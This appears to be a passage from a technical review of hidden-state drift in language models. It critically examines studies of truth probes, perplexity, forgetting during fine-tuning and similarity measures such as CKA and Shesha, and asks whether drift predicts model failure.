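For each altered version, they trained and tested a linear probe and a small neural network on the last token's hidden state. They also asked the model whether each statement was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to that answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, but their scores fell as the statements became less familiar.

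An outdated probe can't explain this decline, because the probes were new each time. A change in which layer works best might explain it, since Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. They also tried only six layers per model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has 80 layers, these were layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last, so more than 40 layers in a row after layer 28 went untested. This model had the steepest declines, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign that scale may make representations less robust, but the untested layers could also be the reason.

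The size of the declines is also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues report a "standardized slope" from a regression of AUROC on perplexity, their measure of unfamiliarity. The usual formula is

$$\beta=b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y},$$

where $b$ is the ordinary slope and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of perplexity and AUROC. With a single predictor, $\beta$ equals the correlation, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Yet the reported slopes include −1.76 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and −5.30 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

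The study must have scaled the slopes some other way, but it doesn't specify how. The standard deviations may have come from a wider set of results. For example, if perplexities of 10, 20 and 30 go with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the ordinary standardised slope is −1, but standard deviations of 40 and 0.1 from a wider set would make it −4. A later analysis in the same study gives −0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, so even slopes for one model and dataset are not comparable across analyses. The sign of each slope still shows whether AUROC rose or fell.

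A flat slope can also mean that a probe had little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of scales because its AUROC started at 0.59. The same problem affects their comparison of MMLU topics, where Virology has the flattest slope (−0.05) but also started at 0.59. The five topics with the longest texts have the five steepest slopes. Differences between topics may therefore reflect text length and initial accuracy more than how robustly the model learned each subject.

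### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

Haller and colleagues used perplexity because developers rarely release their training data. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. To check this measure, the researchers used OLMo, whose training data are public, and counted how often each statement's six-token sequences appeared in those data. Across 12 versions of True-False, the correlation between perplexity and the logarithm of the average count was −0.69, so perplexity accounts for about half the variation in that logarithm. Probe performance also fell as the counts fell, so the basic finding doesn't depend on perplexity.

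Translation is an exception because it markedly lowered the neural-network probe's AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. This could mean that familiar-looking text can still disrupt the representation of truth, as Haller and colleagues suggest, but perplexity is also a poor basis for comparing languages. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/64, the word's perplexity is 64 as one token, 8 as two tokens and 4 as three. Languages whose words split into more tokens can therefore appear more familiar than they are.

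Averaging over tokens can also hide a low probability on a decisive token. If a model gives one token in a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.001 and predicts the rest with near certainty, the perplexity is about 1.007. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact transformer can confidently copy a long enough sequence, there is another sequence that it fails to copy, even though its log-perplexity on that sequence approaches zero as the length grows.

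### Harder statements or brittle knowledge?

Noise may make the task harder. A random typo can turn one year into another and make a true statement false, and punctuation every five characters breaks up most words. A test of how well people judge the same altered statements would help, but the study doesn't include one. The model's own judgements also got worse. On True-False, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B's own judgements was −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. The results therefore fit both brittle knowledge and inputs that are harder to understand.

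Haller and colleagues tried to address a related concern by repeating the analysis on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly. The probes started from a higher AUROC on this subset but declined about as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. However, the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones, so the result shows that noise affects the hidden states even for questions the model originally got right, but not that the hidden states deteriorated while the answers stayed correct. Some of the correct answers must also have been lucky guesses. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 70%, and one in seven of its correct answers is a guess.

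### When answers miss information that is still there

Haller and colleagues found that negation did not affect retrained probes but reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's own judgements. They also cite earlier work in which fixed probes failed on negated statements. The information about truth was therefore still present, but neither fixed probes nor the model's answers made full use of it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found the same gap in several base models. Retrained probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in all six model families tested (4 to 12 billion parameters), but the base models' answers often didn't reflect it. Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, corrected this.

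On another task, post-training made the answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written each German text, and measured performance with $d'$, which corresponds to $d$ in the formula above. On short chat messages, the median probe had a $d'$ of 1.35, but the $d'$ of most models' answers was near zero or negative. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average across three sets of texts.

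Moving a fixed probe between a base model and its post-trained version lowered its score by at most 0.15 on average when the probe was applied to the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the score fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Retrained probes at that token also did worse after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts, so some information had become harder to recover as well as moving. Many of the probes at the text tokens already had the highest score the test could measure, which makes their stability less certain. On the chat messages, where most probes scored below that maximum, the largest drop for any model was 0.16.

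Answers can also disappear because other tokens crowd them out. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the loss on an old task into two parts:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\log p(y\mid x,S)-\log p(S\mid x),$$

where $S$ is the set of possible answers to the old task. The first part measures confusion among the old answers, and the second measures how much probability has leaked to other tokens. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2. If training changes these to 0.06 and 0.01, the right answer becomes ten times less likely, but its share of the two rises from 75% to 86%. In three runs, a 410-million-parameter model that had learned sentiment classification was trained to classify news topics. It then never gave a correct sentiment label as its most likely token. When Ruscio and colleagues considered only the two labels,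 it was right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The representation may also deteriorate if training continues long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable expressions for each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expressions. The models soon stopped producing the missing expressions, but their hidden states still represented them as equivalent to the remaining ones for orders of magnitude more steps.

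The two changes depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. After $t$ steps, the weights move a distance proportional to $\eta t$ if the steps point in a consistent direction, but only about $\eta\sqrt t$ if the directions are random. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the loss of behaviour followed the first pattern and the loss of representation the second. This suggests that random noise in training gradually eroded the representation.

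They found a similar sequence in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French within 100 steps, but its representation of French deteriorated only later. It recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before this deterioration, but relearned it much less readily if the text returned afterwards.

### Better answers with unchanged error probes

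Behaviour can also improve while a probe's accuracy stays the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 checkpoints during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

To study how the model represented mistakes, Bangera and Gupta took solutions it had got right, introduced an error such as adding 3 to a number in an early step, and let the model write the rest. At each checkpoint, they trained a new probe to distinguish the corrupted solutions from the correct ones at a later step that depended on the altered number. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend. They conclude that training improved the model's choice of answers without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

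The evidence for this is limited because there was little improvement to explain. The share of the 128 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study would have missed any change before then. The probes also had almost no room to improve at some layers, with an average AUROC of 0.983 at layer 6.

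Bangera and Gupta suggest that error probes trained on the base model should keep working throughout reinforcement learning. They didn't test this, and steady results from retrained probes don't imply it, because a retrained probe can adjust to a rotation that makes a fixed one fail. They found that a classifier could barely distinguish early from late checkpoints at the reasoning steps, though it had an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer. This is some evidence that the hidden states at the reasoning steps stayed in place, but a linear classifier could miss a rotation of the two classes around their common centre. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the fixed probe lost about twice as much performance as the retrained one during reinforcement learning, so developers would need to test whether an old probe still works.

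## Testing the measures: sensitivity, false alarms and baselines

Researchers should test a drift measure on changes whose effects they already know before using it as an alarm. A good measure responds to changes that alter a model's behavior (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). It should also be close to zero when nothing has changed.

### Random seeds and deleted directions

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) devised a practical test of sensitivity and specificity. They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the original representation. The language models they used were versions of BERT, an older design that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token.

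One specificity test compared BERT models trained from different random seeds. Such models behave much alike on familiar data, so their corresponding layers should be close. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance distinguished layers only when they were at least four or five layers apart.

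One sensitivity test involved deleting directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and measuring how well a probe could still recognise sentiment. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the distance between models trained with different random seeds.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (initially 80%) |
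|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA registered anything unusual. Ding and colleagues explain this with a simple case, in which two matrices differ only in their singular values, $a_i$ and $b_i$. Then

$$d_{\text{Procrustes}}^2=\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4\,\sum_i b_i^4}}.$$

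CKA depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, so the largest ones dominate it. This is why it barely fell when C and D collapsed together in the earlier example.

These tests assume that differences between seeds are unimportant, which is not always true. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured behaviour directly. In each collection of models, they used the best-performing model as the reference, then checked whether models further from it in representation were also further from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

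| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unfamiliar sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

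Procrustes distance was never far behind the best measure in the first three rows. The third row is the most encouraging for predicting failure, because the researchers computed the distances on familiar sentences and the accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But every measure did poorly in the last two rows, which also concern unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests (on HANS it ranged from 0% to nearly 60%), or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

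CKA can also respond strongly to a harmless change. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a result in which moving one input in one of two identical representations reduced CKA almost to zero but left the classes just as separable. Suppose one class has 50 inputs at 1 on a line and the other has 50 at −1. Moving one input from 1 to 1,000,000 lowers CKA between the original and changed representations to about 0.01, but the sign of the coordinate still classifies every input correctly.

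### Rankings depend on the test

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering text, images and graphs. Two of the benchmark's six tests use models that differ only in their training seed. One tests whether models with more distant representations differ more in accuracy, and the other tests whether they differ more in their individual outputs.

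Three tests use groups of models that the researchers trained differently. In one, some models learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In another, the training inputs contained an artificial clue that revealed the label more often for some groups than for others. In the third, the groups saw different amounts of altered training data. A measure does well if it rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The last test checks whether the measure rates nearby layers of one model as more similar than distant ones.

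The benchmark's results for BERT on sentiment classification show how uneven performance can be. The first, second and last rows of the table are rank correlations. The others are areas under a precision-recall curve, which equal 1 when every pair from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. Jaccard similarity measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations.

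| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Artificial clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

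PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but does worst on everything else. CKA and Procrustes distance correlate moderately with how much two models' outputs differ, but not with how much their accuracy differs. This makes sense because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. No measure did consistently well. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models. They based this advice on the final layers of models fine-tuned for classification. Only one of these models, SmolLM2-1.7B, was a modern text generator.

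Which measure performs best depends on how a benchmark defines success. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate families of models, and representational similarity analysis, which correlates dissimilarity matrices, did best overall. The same method did not stand out in *ReSi*. Neither benchmark tested which measure best detects a deployed model's failures.

### What unrelated data score

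Ordinary CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs. In the earlier example, it gave unrelated noise a score of 0.96. If training replaced every hidden state with unrelated noise in that example, drift measured as 1 − CKA would be only about 0.04. Drift would still be 0 if nothing changed, because a matrix compared with itself always scores 1.

The bias can even reverse a result. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to a language model's averaged hidden states increased their apparent similarity to another representation under ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA, which corrects the estimates of similarity between inputs, did not show this increase. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also recommends the correction, based on tests of random matrices with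 up to 250,000 coordinates.

Measuring too few coordinates has the opposite effect. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that CKA and CCA underestimate similarity when neuroscientists can record only some of a brain region's neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reports that a popular corrected version of CKA can then be close to zero even for perfectly aligned representations. Researchers can record every coordinate of an open-weight language model, so this matters only if they sample coordinates to save computation.

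A more general remedy is to measure what a score would be if two representations were unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs in one matrix, so that they no longer match those in the other, and recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

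$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

A CKA of 0.97 looks like near-identity, but with $\tau=0.96$ the calibrated score is only 0.25.

Searching for the best match between layers adds another upward bias. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of that many scores tends to be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search after each shuffle.

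These corrections changed the prominent earlier finding that vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable. In 204 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, which has little bias to correct. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, unrelated representations share about 1% of their neighbours (10/999), however many coordinates they have.

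However, most drift studies need a baseline that shows what score the measure gives when nothing of interest has changed. A shuffled baseline, which represents no relationship, is the wrong one for these studies because a fine-tuned model almost always keeps some relationship to its base model, so we learn little from beating it.

### What ordinary variation scores

For unpaired measures, researchers can estimate this by splitting the reference inputs at random into two sets and measuring the distance between them. Even the simplest measure won't be zero. If two samples of $n$ inputs come from the same distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared distance between their centres is

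$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x-\bar x'\|^2=\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

With 2,304 coordinates that each have a variance of 1, the centres of two samples from the same distribution are typically about 6.8 apart for samples of 100 and 2.1 apart for samples of 1,000. A distance of 7 between this month's prompts and last month's would therefore not be evidence of a shift with 100 prompts from each month, but would be strong evidence with 1,000. The MAUVE score of 0.96 for random samples in Seegmiller and Preum's study is the same kind of baseline.

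The equivalent baseline for training-side drift is to repeat the training with a different random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) supports this with benchmark scores. It changed only the starting values of a LoRA adapter and the order of the data, yet scores varied between runs roughly twice as much as the usual margin of error for a 1,000-question benchmark (3.4 percentage points) would suggest. Likewise, if the hidden states of two harmless runs differ by 10%, a drift of 12% in a third run isn't remarkable. A matched benign fine-tune, such as the one on safe answers about extreme sports, is a stricter baseline because it also involves learning new material.

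Another option is to compare drift with the distance between unrelated inputs. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered images in various ways and measured the cosine distance between the hidden states for the original and altered versions. They divided this by the average distance for pairs of randomly chosen images, which was 0.228. The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter model.

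| Change to the image | Drift relative to unrelated images | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Text overlay | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The cosine distance of 0.177 for text overlays is hard to interpret without a baseline. It is most of the way to the distance between two unrelated images. Wani and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation. It was −3.88 for shifts, so the drift was almost always much smaller than the distance between unrelated images. For text overlays, the two sets of distances overlapped heavily, with a Cohen's d of −0.34.

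They conclude that a model can give the same answer while its hidden states move to a region normally occupied by those of other images. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The 77.7% is an average over text overlays in general, including those that changed the answer. Its standard deviation is larger still (88.6%), so the hidden states must have moved far more for some images than for others. The hidden states also came from the model's generated answer, so part of the drift may reflect different wording.

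The overlay also contained text such as "Answer is X", which named an option the model hadn't chosen, so it was not a neutral change. Random text changed only 6.4% of answers and empty boxes 4.3%, so most of the effect came from the overlay's wording. Because the overlay gave the model a new instruction, a large drift in response to it should hardly count as a false alarm.

Shifting the image turned 694 right answers wrong, but it also turned 618 wrong answers right.

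### Shesha

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes Shesha, a measure of how consistently different parts of a hidden state represent the relationships between inputs. The method divides the coordinates at random into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs within each half. It then correlates the ranks of the two lists of distances and averages over 30 random splits:

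$$\text{Shesha}(X)=\operatorname{avg}_{A,B}\;\rho_s\big(D^{(A)},D^{(B)}\big).$$

A Shesha score near 1 means that the two halves of the coordinates give nearly the same ordering of distances. Unlike CKA, this score can change when the hidden states rotate, because rotation changes which information each coordinate carries. In one demonstration, a rotation lowered Shesha from 0.903 to near zero while CKA stayed at 1. A good model can still have a low score. DINOv2, an image model that transfers well to new tasks, was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six datasets.

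*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) applies the idea to language models in two ways, first to predict whether a model is easy to steer. Raju trained a probe on sentence embeddings, pushed the embeddings along the direction the probe used, and recorded the largest fall in the probe's accuracy. A version of Shesha that compares the model's distances with the class labels correlated with this fall at 0.89 to 0.97, across 35 to 69 embedding models and three tasks. The label-free version correlated at about 0.10 on a standard sentiment task.

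Part of the high correlation is expected, because probes that start out more accurate can lose more accuracy. With two equally common classes, a strong push makes the probe put every text in one class, which leaves its accuracy at 50%. After Raju controlled for two measures of class separation, the correlations were 0.62 to 0.76. The experiment also measured steering by a probe's classifications, not by the text a model writes.

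### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

The second application is detecting drift. Raju ran 200 prompts, in four sets of 50, through 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and what the study treats as its instruction-tuned version. The drift score was

$$\text{drift}=1-\rho_s\big(D_{\text{base}},D_{\text{instruct}}\big),$$

where each $D$ contains the cosine distances between prompts in one model's final layer. Average drift was 25.1% by this score and 12.9% by CKA. Raju concludes that Shesha detects nearly twice as much geometric change, and attributes this to CKA's inability to detect rotation.

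That explanation can't be right. The drift score doesn't split the coordinates of the hidden states, so it is a form of representational similarity analysis, not the split-half measure that depends on rotation. *Geometric Stability* itself points out that rotating all of a model's hidden states leaves every cosine distance between them the same.

The two percentages are also not on the same scale, because one is based on the ranks of distances and the other on squared dot products. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching distances without changing their order can alter CKA. For example, if three inputs on a line move from 0, 1 and 3 to 0, 1 and 10, the order of their distances stays the same, so a rank-based drift score is 0%, while 1 − CKA is 6%. Conversely, if the sides of a nearly equilateral triangle change from 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 to 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, their order reverses,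 so the rank-based score is 200%, while 1 − CKA is about 0.1%.

Much of the gap between Shesha drift and CKA drift can be expected from the measures' different scales. When Raju added random noise to 16 language models, Shesha drift was 1.5 to 1.7 times CKA drift at every noise level. Noise that produced a CKA drift of 12.9% would therefore have produced a Shesha drift of roughly 20%, which leaves only about 5 points of the 25.1% Shesha drift to explain.

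Scale can't explain the gap between Shesha and CKA drift in every model, though. Llama-3.2-1B had a Shesha drift of 34.9% and a CKA drift of 6.7%. Noise with the same effect on CKA would have given a Shesha drift of about 11%, so instruction tuning seems to have rearranged the distances in a way that noise doesn't. The gap may also arise because CKA subtracts the average hidden state and cosine distance does not.

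The inputs may also have differed. Raju applied a chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation, whenever a model came with one. If the instruction-tuned model had a template and the base model did not, the two processed different text, and some of the measured drift came from that difference.

One of the 23 pairs compares Pythia-1B with a version trained on deduplicated data, and doesn't involve instruction tuning. Its Shesha drift was 10.6%, about the same as the 10.9% between Qwen2-0.5B and its instruction-tuned version. This accidental control suggests that a drift of around 10% needn't reflect anything specific to instruction tuning.

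### Thresholds and false alarms

To test whether drift accompanies worse performance, Raju added 51 levels of noise to 26 sentence-embedding models. The table shows average results at four of those levels.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost (points) | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 31.5% |
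| 0.40 | 16.9 | 70.5% | 65.7% | 63.1% |

With the alarm threshold set at 5% for every measure, Shesha reached it at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 models and at the same level in the other seven. But CKA's values are lower, so a 5% threshold is harder for it to reach. Lowering CKA's threshold to about 3.7% would remove most of the difference.

The same problem affects the comparison with Procrustes distance. When the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, Procrustes distance also doubles, while the drift measured by Shesha and CKA more than quadruples. Procrustes distance is therefore much larger than the other two for small disturbances and crosses any low threshold first. With a threshold of 15%, it would have triggered an alarm at about the noise level where Shesha reached 5%.

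Raju measured false alarms in a separate test on language models modified with LoRA adapters of different sizes. An alarm counted as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. In the paper's text, the false-alarm rates are 44% for Procrustes distance and 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. In a figure caption, they are 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for Shesha, based on 124 observations. Both sets of rates support the claim of a sixfold difference, but *The Geometric Canary* doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its figures for quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, also conflict. Shesha drift for 8-bit weights is 0.74% in the text and 2.1% in a table.

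AUROC provides a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. On the LoRA test, it was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA, so all three ranked harmful changes above harmless ones almost equally well. With thresholds set to give each measure a 5% false-alarm rate, Shesha detected 90.2% of harmful changes and Procrustes distance detected 85.4%. If the test included 41 harmful changes, the smallest number that fits both percentages, the difference is two detections.

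The measures also predicted accuracy loss under noise about equally well. In the embedding models, the correlations were 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance. They were 0.90 to 0.92 in 15 language models that Raju disturbed with noise, quantization or LoRA adapters. Raju takes these results as confirmation that drift reliably predicts degradation.

The correlation between drift and accuracy loss under injected noise is weak evidence that drift predicts failure under natural shifts, because the noise caused both. Any quantity that rises steadily with noise, including the noise level itself, would correlate with accuracy loss in this experiment. Real changes in prompts or training data can move hidden states in directions that don't affect the readout, or that even improve the answers. A stronger test would include changes that cause as much drift as the harmful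 ones without harming performance, such as a matched benign fine-tune or a random-text control.

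## Whether more drift means more failure

The hope that drift can warn of failure rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Distribution shift moves a model's hidden states.
2. The movement reflects more than features that don't matter to the answer, such as the length of the prompt.
3. The readout uses the part of the hidden state that moved.
4. Nothing later in the model's processing corrects the effect.

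Even if all four are true, hidden states that move further don't necessarily produce more failures, because a movement that affects the answer could improve it. For more drift to mean more failure, most such movements must also make the answer worse.

### The case for the argument

A simple readout shows why the argument is plausible. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by the sign of a score, $s=w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ contains the readout's weights. If the hidden state changes by $\Delta h$ and the weights by $\Delta w$, the score changes by

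$$\Delta s=w\cdot\Delta h+\Delta w\cdot(h+\Delta h).$$

When only the inputs change, $\Delta w$ is zero and the score can change by at most $\|w\|\,\|\Delta h\|$, so only large drift can change it much. If the drift has a random direction, the typical change is this maximum divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, which still grows in proportion to the size of the drift. This fits the noise-injection tests, in which accuracy fell as drift rose.

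Some evidence from ordinary training also links more drift to more failure. The method in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* penalises changes to the strongest directions of each weight matrix. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics, it kept hidden states closer to those of the base model than standard fine-tuning did. It also raised average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6 points over standard fine-tuning. In Seegmiller and Preum's data, shift and loss rose together as prompts grew further apart in time. Nghiem and colleagues found that drift magnitude alone was a fairly good signal of misalignment.

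Under this formula, a small drift can change the answer when a much larger one does not. Suppose $w$ is (0, 1) and $h$ is (10, 0.1), so the score is 0.1. Moving $h$ to (5, 0.1) is a drift of 50% but leaves the score unchanged. Moving it to (10, −0.1) is a drift of only 2%, but it makes the score negative and reverses the answer.

### Length and content in few-shot prompts

Unfamiliar inputs nearly always move hidden states to some extent, but it is harder to establish that their unfamiliarity caused the movement, because a longer prompt can move hidden states whatever it contains. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured the effect of length in few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before the question. Examples usually help, but sometimes they seem to make answers worse, and one explanation is that they distort the model's hidden states.

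Ovcharov gave 12 open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters two tasks, with and without examples. One was to sort 204 Ukrainian news texts into seven topics, and the other was to predict the outcomes of 196 Ukrainian court cases. Ten models gave valid answers. The examples made prompts five to eight times longer, so Ovcharov added a control that replaced them with random text of the same length. If $h_0$, $h_{\text{few}}$ and $h_{\text{rand}}$ are the hidden states at the answer position with no examples, with examples and with random text, the "content delta" is

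$$\big[1-\cos(h_0,h_{\text{few}})\big]-\big[1-\cos(h_0,h_{\text{rand}})\big].$$

The table gives the results for news.

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Change with examples (points) | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content delta | Random text as share of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 33.3% | +23.5 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | +47.5 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
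| Falcon3 7B | 28.9% | +29.4 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | +37.3 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0% | +26.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4% | +26.0 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | +35.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8% | +14.7 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% | +2.5 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
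| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3% | −2.5 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |

Ovcharov reports that the raw shift did not predict how much the examples helped (r = 0.20, p = 0.59), but models with a larger content delta benefited more (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). If more drift harmed performance, both correlations should be negative.

The two figures differ less than they seem to, because 0.20 is an ordinary correlation and 0.65 is a rank correlation. In the table's data, the ordinary correlation is 0.37 for raw shift and 0.42 for content delta, while the rank correlation is 0.41 for raw shift and 0.65 for content delta. The control therefore makes a clear difference only to the rank correlation.

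Length also accounts for less of the shift than Ovcharov's summary suggests. The summary gives a range of 40% to 79%, but in the table the share ranges from 11% to 79% and is below 40% in eight of the ten models. Llama is the striking exception. Without the control, its shift looks similar to Falcon3 7B's, but random text produced most of Llama's shift.

Two models did worse on at least one task when given examples. Llama 3.3 70B got five fewer news texts and two fewer court cases right, and Qwen3 14B got one fewer court case right. Neither model's loss was statistically significant. The paper states that these two models have the lowest content deltas, but Qwen3 14B has only the fourth lowest, and it gained 35 points on news. The study can therefore test whether drift predicts how much examples help, but not whether drift predicts failure, because it contains no clear failure.

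With only ten models, the rank correlation between content delta and benefit also depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out Gemma and Llama lowers it to 0.30. Ovcharov reports that leaving out Granite lowers it to 0.50, but by the values in the table it rises to 0.86, because Granite fits the pattern worst.

Accuracy without examples may explain most of the link. Models that did poorly without examples had more to gain from them, and their hidden states also changed more. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored 6.9% without them, below the 14% expected from guessing among seven topics, so the examples may mainly have taught it how to answer. Controlling for accuracy without examples reduces the rank correlation between content delta and benefit from 0.65 to less than 0.1.

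Subtracting one cosine distance from another doesn't separate length from content, either. Suppose random text rotates the hidden state by 60 degrees in one direction and examples rotate it by 60 degrees in the opposite direction. Both cosine distances are 0.5, so the content delta is 0, although the two states are 120 degrees apart. The subtraction can also give equal rotations unequal shares of the shift. If length rotates the hidden state by 20 degrees and content adds another 20 in the same direction, length accounts for 26% of the measured shift and content for 74%. Measuring the distance between $h_{\text{few}}$ and $h_{\text{rand}}$ directly would avoid the first problem.

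Random text is also an imperfect control because, as Ovcharov notes, it differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar as well as content. Ovcharov suggests shuffled examples or examples with wrong labels as finer controls.

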